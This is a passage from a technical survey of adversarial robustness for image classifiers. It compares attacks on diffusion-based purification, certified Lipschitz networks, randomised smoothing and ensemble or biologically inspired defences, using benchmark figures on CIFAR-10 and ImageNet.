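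Lee and Kim instead attacked a shortened filter that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. The resulting images reduced accuracy with the full filter to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when PGD used adjoint gradients and 81.45% with BPDA. AutoAttack reduced accuracy only to 63.60% using gradients from the shortened filter, so the original figure was too high both because the gradients were poor and because the attack was ill-suited to random defences.

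*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) saves memory differently, by storing only the partly cleaned images and recomputing one denoising step at a time during backpropagation. It also adds a loss that pushes each partly cleaned image away from the noisy image at the same noise level, which gives the attack a useful signal early in the long chain. Kang, Song and Li report that it lowers accuracy further than earlier attacks did, by more than 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than 10 on ImageNet.

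*DiffBreak* reports faults in earlier programs for computing exact gradients. In some, rounding made the backward pass use slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. With these faults corrected, a ten-step attack reduced accuracy to 48.05% when each image went through the filter once, and Kang and colleagues' extra loss gave no consistent advantage over a standard attack.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) cites two other estimates for CIFAR-10. The 45.83% estimate comes from *ADBM*, which used PGD with exact gradients averaged over many draws. The 16.8% estimate comes from the "deterministic white-box" test associated with *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), in which the attacker knows every random number the filter will use. The table lists these results and others explained below. All budgets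 are ℓ∞.

| Evaluation | Images and budget | Attack and conditions | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, shortened filter | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DiffAttack | Over 20 points below earlier attacks |
| *ADBM* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, exact gradients | 45.83% |
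| *DiffBreak* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, exact gradients, one submission | 48.05% |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | DiffHammer, worst of ten draws | 22.66% |
| *DiffBreak* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack, exact gradients, worst of ten draws | 17.19% |
| *DiffBreak* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same, majority vote of ten draws | 39.45% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Random numbers known | 16.8% |
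| Liu and Wei | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD, random numbers known | 23.7% |
| Nie and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 40.93% |
| Lee and Kim | ImageNet, 4/255 | PGD, shortened filter | 38.71% |
| Kang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | DiffAttack | Over 10 points below earlier attacks |
| *DiffBreak* | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack, exact gradients, worst of eight draws | 12.11% |
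| Liu and Wei | ImageNet, 4/255 | BPDA, random numbers known | 29.5% |

Several of these tests used only 256 or 512 images, and the classifiers behind the filter differed, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Three separate projects produced similar estimates, between 45% and 49%, which are the best available figures for an attacker who submits each image once without knowing the random numbers.

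Poor gradients have made other purifiers look more robust than they are, too. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input image only to guide the denoising. Its gradient therefore requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default. Its developers claimed 92.67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with one classifier. *DiffBreak* restores the missing gradients and reports 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 cleaned copies.

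RDC's likelihood step also needs second derivatives, and RDC's developers relied on BPDA to attack it. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of step in front of an ordinary classifier, at half the usual budget. Average accuracy was 69.57% under BPDA but 40.55% under PGD with gradients computed through the step. RDC's classifier may resist attacks better than an ordinary one, but this result makes RDC's 75.67% harder to trust.

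### An attacker who tries again

Most of the early tests cleaned each attacked image only once, so they could miss attacks that work only some of the time. When Wang and colleagues attacked DiffPure, 46.3% of images fooled the classifier on some cleaning runs but not on others. Someone trying to get past a login check needs only one success and could submit the same picture ten times.

The DiffHammer attack also changes how the attacker averages gradients. If two groups of draws have different weak points, their average gradient may produce a perturbation that works on neither. DiffHammer estimates which draws share a weak point and gives those more weight. It left 22.66% accuracy when any error in ten draws counted as a success for the attacker. A standard attack with corrected gradients was stronger, leaving 17.19%.

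The worst-of-ten count is harsh because the filter makes mistakes even without an attack. On unmodified CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 90.98%, but only 76.56% of the images got the right label on all ten draws. Part of the drop to 17.19% comes from these mistakes, which a defender can reduce by cleaning an image several times and taking the most common label. In *DiffBreak*'s tests, this majority vote with ten copies kept 39.45% accuracy under the standard attack. Accuracy was 39.45% under a corrected version of DiffAttack and 38.28% under a corrected version of DiffHammer, so neither attack did meaningfully better.

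### What remains when the random numbers are fixed

In DiffPure's original tests, Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising steps with deterministic ones. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defence, but Liu and Wei argue that its main effect is to weaken the attack.

They fixed the random seed so the filter used the same random numbers in the attack and the test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the other 48 points to gradient masking caused by randomness. That split depends on how strong the comparison attack is. With the random numbers kept secret, their own attack with averaged gradients left accuracy at 59.3%, while Lee and Kim's left it at 46.84%. Against Lee and Kim's attack, secrecy adds only about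 23 points, and the other 25 are due to the weakness of the original attack.

Liu and Wei also looked for the source of the 23.7%. They found that the filter protects the classifier because, for a fixed set of random numbers, it maps similar images to nearly the same output. In one measurement, a cloud of slightly different versions of an image had a radius of 1.00 before cleaning and 0.24 afterwards. When the random numbers varied, the radius grew to 3.28. The protection does not come from moving attacked images back towards the originals. Cleaning increased the average ℓ2 distance to the original from 1.08 to 3.64, mainly because the filter's random numbers change small details.

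A simple model shows how denoising can shrink some perturbations and keep others. If images follow a normal distribution, one small step of size h towards more probable images multiplies a deviation by

1 − h/σ²,

where σ² is the variance of images in that direction. With h = 0.005, a direction in which images vary a lot (σ² = 1) gives a factor of 0.995, and one in which they hardly vary (σ² = 0.01) gives 0.5. After ten steps, 95% of the first deviation remains but only 0.1% of the second. A diffusion model behaves similarly. It suppresses changes that photographs rarely show and keeps those that resemble natural variation.

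The more noise levels the filter uses, the more it shrinks a random perturbation and the more robust it becomes:

| Noise levels used | Share of a random perturbation left | Robust accuracy, random numbers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

This shrinkage roughly predicts the robustness. At 100 levels, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to about 1.8/255. Accuracy should therefore match the share of cleaned images that the classifier still classifies correctly under an attack of that smaller size. The predicted accuracy was 26.0%, and the measured accuracy was 23.7%. For a deterministic denoiser, the prediction was 10.6% and the measurement was 10.9%.

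A version that skips the first stage, which adds noise, and only denoises did better, with 34.9% at 100 levels. The protection that remains when the random numbers are fixed therefore seems to come from the denoising. If it came from noise masking the perturbation, leaving out the noise should have made the classifier more vulnerable.

### Should the attacker know the random numbers?

Even a white-box attacker may not know the filter's random numbers, because the filter can draw them after the attacker has submitted the image. Suppose the filter has ten equally likely draws for an image, and each has its own perturbation that fools the classifier on that draw only. Accuracy is then 0% against an attacker who knows the draw, but 90% against one who must choose a perturbation beforehand and so succeeds one time in ten. More computation cannot close that gap, and it would be a mistake to call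 it gradient masking.

In general, choosing the perturbation after seeing the draw can only help the attacker:

min over δ of [average accuracy over draws] ≥ average over draws of [min over δ of accuracy].

A test with fixed random numbers is meant to measure the right-hand side, which is a pessimistic figure for a defence that faces each attacker once. In Liu and Wei's experiments, accuracy was still 77.4% when perturbations computed for one fixed draw were tested on another, so an attacker gains little from knowing the wrong draw.

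Liu and Wei object that averaging gradients amounts to a transfer attack, since the attacker optimises against the average over draws and then faces a single new one. The directions found by averaging had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with those computed for the actual draw. But a real attacker who cannot see the draw is in the same position, so the perturbation that works best on average is the right one to look for. The low similarity shows how much hiding the draw helps the defence and is not evidence against averaging, although a better search might still find a better perturbation.

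One argument for fixing the random numbers is that keeping them secret protects less than the example suggests. In the example, an attacker who submits the same image ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Spam filters and similar systems often can't limit attempts, and a careless program may draw its random numbers from a seed that an attacker can guess. Fixing the numbers also makes the test more reliable, because noisy gradients can no longer cause an attack to fail. The test then shows how much of the perturbation the filter itself neutralises, which is useful for judging whether a better diffusion model would help.

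For a single submission with secret random numbers, the true accuracy of DiffPure is probably between the fixed-number estimates of 17% to 24% and the 46% measured with averaged gradients. It could be even lower, because the attacks behind the fixed-number estimates may also have missed some perturbations. The majority vote is the most useful test for a deployed system because it reduces the effect of chance on the filter and gives the attacker no secret information. Accuracy in that test was still only 39.45%.

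### Smooth changes, and the comparison with adversarial training

Even a majority vote failed when *DiffBreak* changed the threat model. It replaced the limit on each colour value with a limit on LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal values to measure how different two images look. Its low-frequency attack alters neighbouring pixels together, so the changes are smooth and the filter's noise does not easily hide them. DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, with a vote over 128 copies, and to 0% on ImageNet. These results do not measure robustness within the 8/255 budget, which the attack may exceed, but they fit Liu and Wei's finding that denoising preserves changes resembling natural variation.

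*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for another version of DiffPure under the same attack. It also reports substantially better results for its own purifier, but these need independent testing.

Lee and Kim found that DiffPure was less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than adversarial training, reversing the original case for it. With classifiers of the same size, DiffPure kept 46.84% accuracy under their attack, while an adversarially trained network kept 66.01% under PGD and 63.38% under AutoAttack. Running the filter eight times with gradually increasing noise raised DiffPure's accuracy to 55.82%, still well below the adversarially trained network's.

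DiffPure held up much better against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. Lee and Kim measured 79.45% accuracy, close to the original claim of 78.58%. A network trained specifically against ℓ2 attacks reached 85.05%, so DiffPure came within six points of it without training on any attacks, at least when the attacker did not know the random numbers.

Nie and colleagues had also suggested putting the filter in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Under Lee and Kim's attack, adding the filter lowered robust accuracy. One such classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy alone, 58.24% behind a filter with 100 noise levels and 52.97% behind one with 200.

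## Changing the structure of the classifier

DiffPure cleans the image and leaves the classifier unchanged. Other defenses change the structure of the classifier. Some developers choose a structure for which they can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. Others choose one that seems hard to fool and test it by attacking it, so a better attack can show that it is less robust than they reported.

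### Bounding how fast the scores can change

A proof becomes possible when a network's output cannot change faster than a known rate. A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for every two images x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖,

with distance usually measured by the ℓ2 norm. Suppose a two-class network uses the sign of f as its label, with K = 2, and f(x) = 0.6. An attacker has to bring f down to zero, which takes a perturbation of length at least 0.6/2 = 0.3. The safe radius is always the margin divided by the bound.

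With more than two classes, the margin is the top score minus the second-highest. If the vector of scores moves no further than the image does, the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the length of the perturbation, because one score can fall while the other rises. A margin of 0.5 therefore guarantees that no perturbation shorter than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, changes the predicted class. Computing this radius requires running the network once, without an attack.

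For a deep network, multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but it is usually far too large. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a K of about 3,300, and a margin of 10 then guarantees a radius of only 0.003. The network may be much steadier than this bound suggests, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next one stretches most, and multiplying the constants does not account for that.

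Developers therefore build the layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does any stack of them. Ordinary gradient steps don't keep the matrices orthogonal during training. One solution is to train an unconstrained matrix and convert it to an orthogonal one at every step. The Cayley transform, for example, turns any matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Such conversions are slow, which has kept most certified networks small.

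Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid the conversion by turning each matrix slightly at every step:

X ← X · exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A.

The exponential of such an A is orthogonal. For small steps, the first few terms of its series, I + A + A²/2, are accurate enough and take only a few matrix multiplications. The small errors add up, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

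Convolutions, the small filters that most image networks slide across a picture, need replacing too. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the picture and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

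A bound of 1 guarantees little if the top two scores are nearly equal, so these networks also need a training objective that widens the gap between them. For the ImageNet networks, Hu and colleagues trained for radii up to 1.5 times the radius they meant to certify.

### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

The table shows how Lipschitz-bounded networks have improved on CIFAR-10. The Cayley network uses the transform above, the AOL network has layers that become almost orthogonal during training, and BRONet was the strongest earlier design in most comparisons. The radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 in the ℓ2 norm.

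| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet's layers, synthetic images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

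Training on synthetic images from a diffusion model helped more than changing the structure. It raised certified accuracy at the largest radius by about 12 points for both designs. Among the networks trained on these images, LipNeXt leads by 1.3 points at that radius and by 5.5 points in clean accuracy, and it has more than seven times as many weights.

On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 0.14. BRONet reached 37.6% without synthetic images and 40.7% with them, so LipNeXt's lead is 3.6 points in the first comparison but only 0.5 in the second. The improvement is clearer at a radius of 1, where LipNeXt reaches 22.4% and an earlier network reached 14.2%, but LipNeXt's clean accuracy at that setting is only 41.0%.

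Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy kept improving as networks got larger. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide, which takes about 16 times as many weights, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 blocks added only 0.6 percentage points.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which Chen, Dong and colleagues used to certify their diffusion classifiers, works with any network. A base classifier labels many copies of the image, each with added noise of standard deviation σ, and the proof of robustness is based on the vote among these labels. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) were the first to show exactly what this vote guarantees.

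Let p be the winning label's share of the votes. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ‖δ‖. Since the proof uses nothing about the base classifier except p, it has to allow for the most harmful classifier that fits. Cohen and colleagues showed that this is a linear one, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and all its wrong labels on the far side. Moving towards that boundary reduces the winner's share to

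Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹ and turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. Take σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9. The boundary is then 1.28 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.32. A perturbation of length 0.25 leaves the winner with at least 61% of the votes, and one of length 0.32 could reduce it to half. The general formula gives the same radius when the winner has 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1:

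R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ) = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

No proof based on these two shares alone can guarantee a larger radius, because the linear classifier really would fail beyond it.

Nobody can compute the shares exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound was wrong. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the test can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

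More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, the classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unmodified images correctly, while the one with σ = 1 labelled only 44% correctly. The base classifier must also be trained on noisy images, or it will do badly on nearly all the copies.

An attacker within the safe radius can still keep the classifier from answering. In everyday use, the program would take far fewer votes and abstain when no label is clearly ahead, and a perturbation slightly shorter than R can make the vote nearly a tie. The classifier then often abstains, but it almost never gives a wrong label.

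### How much of the usual budget a certificate covers

The radius of 0.32 is an ℓ2 distance, whereas most tests of adversarial training use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than five times the certified radius. The radius covers every ℓ∞ perturbation only up to about 1.5/255, but it also covers a change of about 82/255 to a single colour value, which is far more than the ℓ∞ budget. The two limits therefore allow different attacks, and certified accuracy at 0.32 is weak evidence of robust accuracy at 8/255.

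Smoothing would need much more noise to cover the corner. At σ = 0.25, the corner is nearly seven standard deviations away, and 100,000 unanimous votes can certify only 3.8. At σ = 0.5, the winning class would need 99.975% of the votes. The corner is even farther away in larger pictures. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a budget of 4/255, it is at an ℓ2 distance of 6.1.

### Removing the noise before the vote

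The requirement that the base classifier handle noisy images rules out most existing classifiers. In 2020, researchers got around this by training a separate network to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labelled each copy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced that network with a ready-made diffusion model. To label one noisy copy, the program takes these steps:

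1. Find the diffusion model's noise level t at which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ². For σ = 0.5, αₜ is 0.8.
2. Multiply the noisy copy by √αₜ, so that it looks like the mixtures the diffusion model saw in training.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its best guess at the clean image.
4. Classify the result.

Repeating this up to 100,000 times and counting the labels gives a certificate by the same formula. DiffPure uses the same components, but it denoises in many steps and usually labels only one result, so it gives no certificate.

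A single denoising step worked better here than the full process. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the model already has all the information about the photograph at the first step. Each further step adds fresh noise, and the model has to generate new details to replace those the noise destroys. Their method is still slow. Their CIFAR-10 system processes 825 copies a second, so certifying an image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

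The table compares it with earlier forms of smoothing, including PixelDP, the first with a proof. The columns give certified accuracy at different ℓ2 radii.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2019) | 22.0% | 2.0% | – | 16.0% | – |
| Smoothing with the exact radius (2019) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% |
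| Specially trained denoiser (2020) | 56.0% | 41.0% | 19.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the diffusion denoiser's advantage, because its classifiers were also larger and trained on many extra images. The CIFAR-10 figures in the table also required some fine-tuning of the classifier. The advantage disappears at large radii. On ImageNet at a radius of 3, the diffusion denoiser certified 13.1% of images, while a network trained specifically for smoothing certified 23.4%.

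When the noise is strong, the denoiser sometimes produces a convincing picture of something else. Jang and Kim (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, found that a classifier's confidence helps identify such pictures. They used confidence to choose the images for fine-tuning, and claim the best certified accuracy of any denoised-smoothing method on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The certified diffusion classifier of 2024 also improved on the table's CIFAR-10 figures, with 70.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

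Smoothing does much better than Lipschitz-bounded networks on large photographs. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reported for smoothing seven years earlier. Hu and colleagues reply that a guarantee with a 0.1% chance of error is unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more noisy copies. But when the votes are unanimous, doubling the number of copies is enough to reduce the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. Their objection to the amount of computation is stronger, because LipNeXt certifies an image in one run, whereas smoothing takes thousands. This is why researchers have usually tested smoothing on 1,000 ImageNet pictures or fewer.

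### Many resolutions and many layers

Classifiers without a proof of robustness can be much faster, and papers have claimed that several are nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) bases its design on the way people see an object through a stream of slightly different views as their eyes move. Its classifier receives a CIFAR-10 image at four resolutions at once (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across), and each version has random noise, a small random shift and slight changes of contrast and colour.

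They also attached a small linear classifier to each layer of the network and found that a perturbation computed to fool the last layer left most of the earlier ones correct. When an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still classified it as a dog. A vote among the layers might therefore resist an attack that fools any one of them. However, each perturbation targeted only one layer, so the experiment could not show how the layers would respond to an attack on all of them at once.

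Ordinary averaging is a poor way to combine the layers, because one extreme score can outweigh the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives the class.
3. For each class, take the k-th highest of the remaining scores, and choose the class with the highest result.

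Suppose three layers give "dog" and "car" the scores (5, 2), (4, 3) and (1, 20), and an attacker has fooled the third layer. The average scores are 3.3 for "dog" and 8.3 for "car", so averaging returns "car". CrossMax's first step changes the scores to (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−19, 0), and its second step changes nothing. The second-highest score is then 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so CrossMax returns "dog".

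Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and reported 71.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100 they reported 48.16%, compared with 42.67% for the leading adversarially trained network. Adding light adversarial training raised their two figures to 78.13% and 51.28%, which exceeded the record for each dataset. Their results came from combining three copies of the defence. The CIFAR-10 figures were measured on only 128 images, so the 71.88% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

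Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued that gradient masking did not explain their network's robustness. When they started from a blank picture and took gradient steps towards a class, they got images that people could recognise as that class. This suggested that the gradients were informative and that the network relied on features people use.

### How the ensemble failed

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the defence with its published code and tested whether the original attack was strong enough to measure its robustness. They replaced the network's last layer with one built so that every image had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence that the defence was robust.

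They also plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes. Fixing the random choices removed most of the spikes, which suggested that the noise was one cause. The other cause was CrossMax. Its output depends on whichever layer gives the k-th highest score, and this layer changes as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this change as an advantage because the attacker's target keeps moving, but it also makes the gradient a poor guide, much as switching neurons do in k-Winners-Take-All.

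The remedy was to compute the perturbation on a copy of the network that averages its layers, then use that perturbation against the real network. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images, at a perturbation size of 8/255, as the attack improved.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
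| The same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

None of these techniques was new. The first version of the re-evaluation had its own mistake, which let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found it, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

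This test covered only the released version of the defence. The larger combination that scored 71.88% and the adversarially trained version that scored 78.13% were not public, so no outside researchers have measured how far those figures would fall. But both combine their layers with CrossMax and were tested with AutoAttack, which overstated the released version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 50 points. The recognisable images were also poor evidence of robustness. Many robust networks have gradients that people can interpret, but this network has them too and is hardly robust.

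### Filters modelled on the visual cortex

VOneNet, introduced in 2020, copies biology more closely than Fort and Lakshminarayanan did. Its first layer imitates V1, the first area of the primate cortex to process images, with a fixed set of filters that respond to edges of various orientations and sizes. Its developers based the filters' settings on recordings of monkeys' neurons and added random noise that grows with a neuron's activity, as it does in the animals. They reported robustness comparable to that of adversarially trained models.

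*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) points out that this comparison used perturbations one-sixteenth of the usual size. Su and Kempe repeated it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 8/255 and a small three-layer network. Under PGD, the version with the V1 layer kept 9.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while the adversarially trained version kept 31.5%. Both had clean accuracy of about 58%. When they removed the noise from the V1 layer, accuracy under PGD fell below 1%.

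Su and Kempe then replaced the monkey-based filters with wavelet scattering, a standard mathematical transform, followed by random noise. Accuracy under PGD rose to 24.8%, though clean accuracy fell to 46.1%. This suggests that such a layer does not need to imitate neurons closely to provide whatever protection it does. But without noise the wavelet network had almost no robustness either, and with noise its accuracy was 39.9% under AutoAttack, far higher than under the simpler PGD. The randomness evidently weakened AutoAttack and may have weakened PGD to a lesser degree, so even 24.8% could overestimate the network's robustness.

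Other work on these front ends measures robustness to ordinary corruptions, such as blur or fog, which involve no attacker. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) used 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and its title states the opposite of Su and Kempe's conclusion. Both conclusions could be true, since a filter that helps against ordinary corruptions may do nothing against a perturbation computed to fool the network.

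### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Adversarially trained networks usually lose some clean accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) tries to recover it by running a standard network and a robust one side by side and mixing their class probabilities. In its simplest form, with a weight w between 0 and 1,

mixed probabilities = (1 − w) · standard + w · robust.

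An attacker can make the standard network give a wrong class a probability of 1, but no more than that. If the robust network still prefers the correct class by a lead of m, the mixture keeps the correct label whenever

w · m > 1 − w.

With w = 0.75, a lead of one-third is enough for the robust network to override the standard one. On an unmodified image, the standard network can correct a mistake that the robust network makes with low confidence. If the robust network scores the wrong class 0.2 higher than the right one, and the standard network scores the right class 0.98 higher, the weighted leads are 0.15 for the wrong class and 0.245 for the right class, so the combined classifier chooses correctly.

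The calculation depends on mixing probabilities rather than raw scores. Raw scores have no upper limit, so an attacker could raise one of the standard network's scores until it outweighed anything the robust network returned. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) also found in experiments that mixing probabilities gave the better balance between accuracy and robustness. It tested both options with ten-step PGD, a fairly weak attack.

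The RobustBench entry that combines a robust network with a more accurate one works in this general way. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 1.5 points higher than the record holder's, but its robust accuracy is 4 points lower. Mixing cannot add robustness that neither network has, and it loses some, because an image that the robust network labels correctly by a narrow lead becomes vulnerable again. If the robust network's lead is proven to stay above (1 − w)/w within some radius, the mixture is also provably robust within that radius.

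### Different structures, same training

Adversarial training works with almost any network, so the fairest way to measure how much structure contributes to robustness is to keep the training fixed and change only the network. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this on ImageNet in *Robust Principles*. They started from ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and made four changes in turn, keeping the number of weights at about 26 million.

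| Network, with each change added to the last | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| More layers, fewer channels in each | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| Gentler reduction of the image at the start | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| Channels rescaled according to the whole image | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| Smooth activation function | 62.02% | 39.65% |

The last change replaces the ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Earlier work attributes the curve's benefit to better gradients during training, whereas k-Winners-Take-All was meant to degrade them. This explanation makes sense for adversarial training, because the network learns from perturbations that its own gradients help to find.

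These experiments used a quick, one-step form of adversarial training. With full adversarial training, the redesign raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%. An ordinary network with 127 million weights, nearly five times as many, reached only 42.00%. The redesign also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images by six percentage points.

On CIFAR-10 the same principles helped much less, and the benefit shrank as training improved. For WideResNet-70-16, the gain was 1.94 points with plain adversarial training, 1.31 with a million synthetic images and 0.38 with 50 million. From the first of these setups to the last, the better training recipe and extra images raised the unmodified network's score by 20 points. The redesign helped more in a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, which went from 61.66% to 65.11% with a million synthetic images. But Huang and colleagues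 list 63.35% for an unmodified network trained on the same number of images for the same number of passes, so a weak baseline may account for about half of that gain.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained them alongside ConvNeXts, a modern convolutional design. Both became more robust when a few overlapping convolutions replaced the step that cuts the image into separate patches. Peng and colleagues similarly found that more overlap between patches gave ResNet-50 higher robust accuracy. In Singh and colleagues' tests, the change helped even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, which were not used in training. The modified ConvNeXt was the most robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and the modified transformer was the most robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

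Rankings from ordinary training are a poor guide to these results. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) finds that transformers resist large perturbations best, but notes that its conclusions about normally trained networks apply only to normal training. Even under adversarial training, the better structure can depend on the details of the objective. In the ImageNet experiments of Huang and colleagues, a vision transformer was slightly more robust than a ConvNeXt, but the ConvNeXt was more robust when both were trained with the added term that aligns them with a diffusion model.

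## Limits set by data, size, geometry and the choice of threat

A better objective or structure helps only if a robust classifier exists and a learner can find it with the data and computation available. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. Theorists have proved that each of the first three obstacles exists for some invented task. Whether those proofs apply to photographs depends on their assumptions.

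### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study two classes of inputs with d coordinates each. One class is centred on an unknown point θ and the other on −θ, with normally distributed noise of the same variance on every coordinate.

For example, let d be 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner flips the sign of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Training on a single example gives a clean accuracy of 99.99%. The weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.1, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 coordinates.

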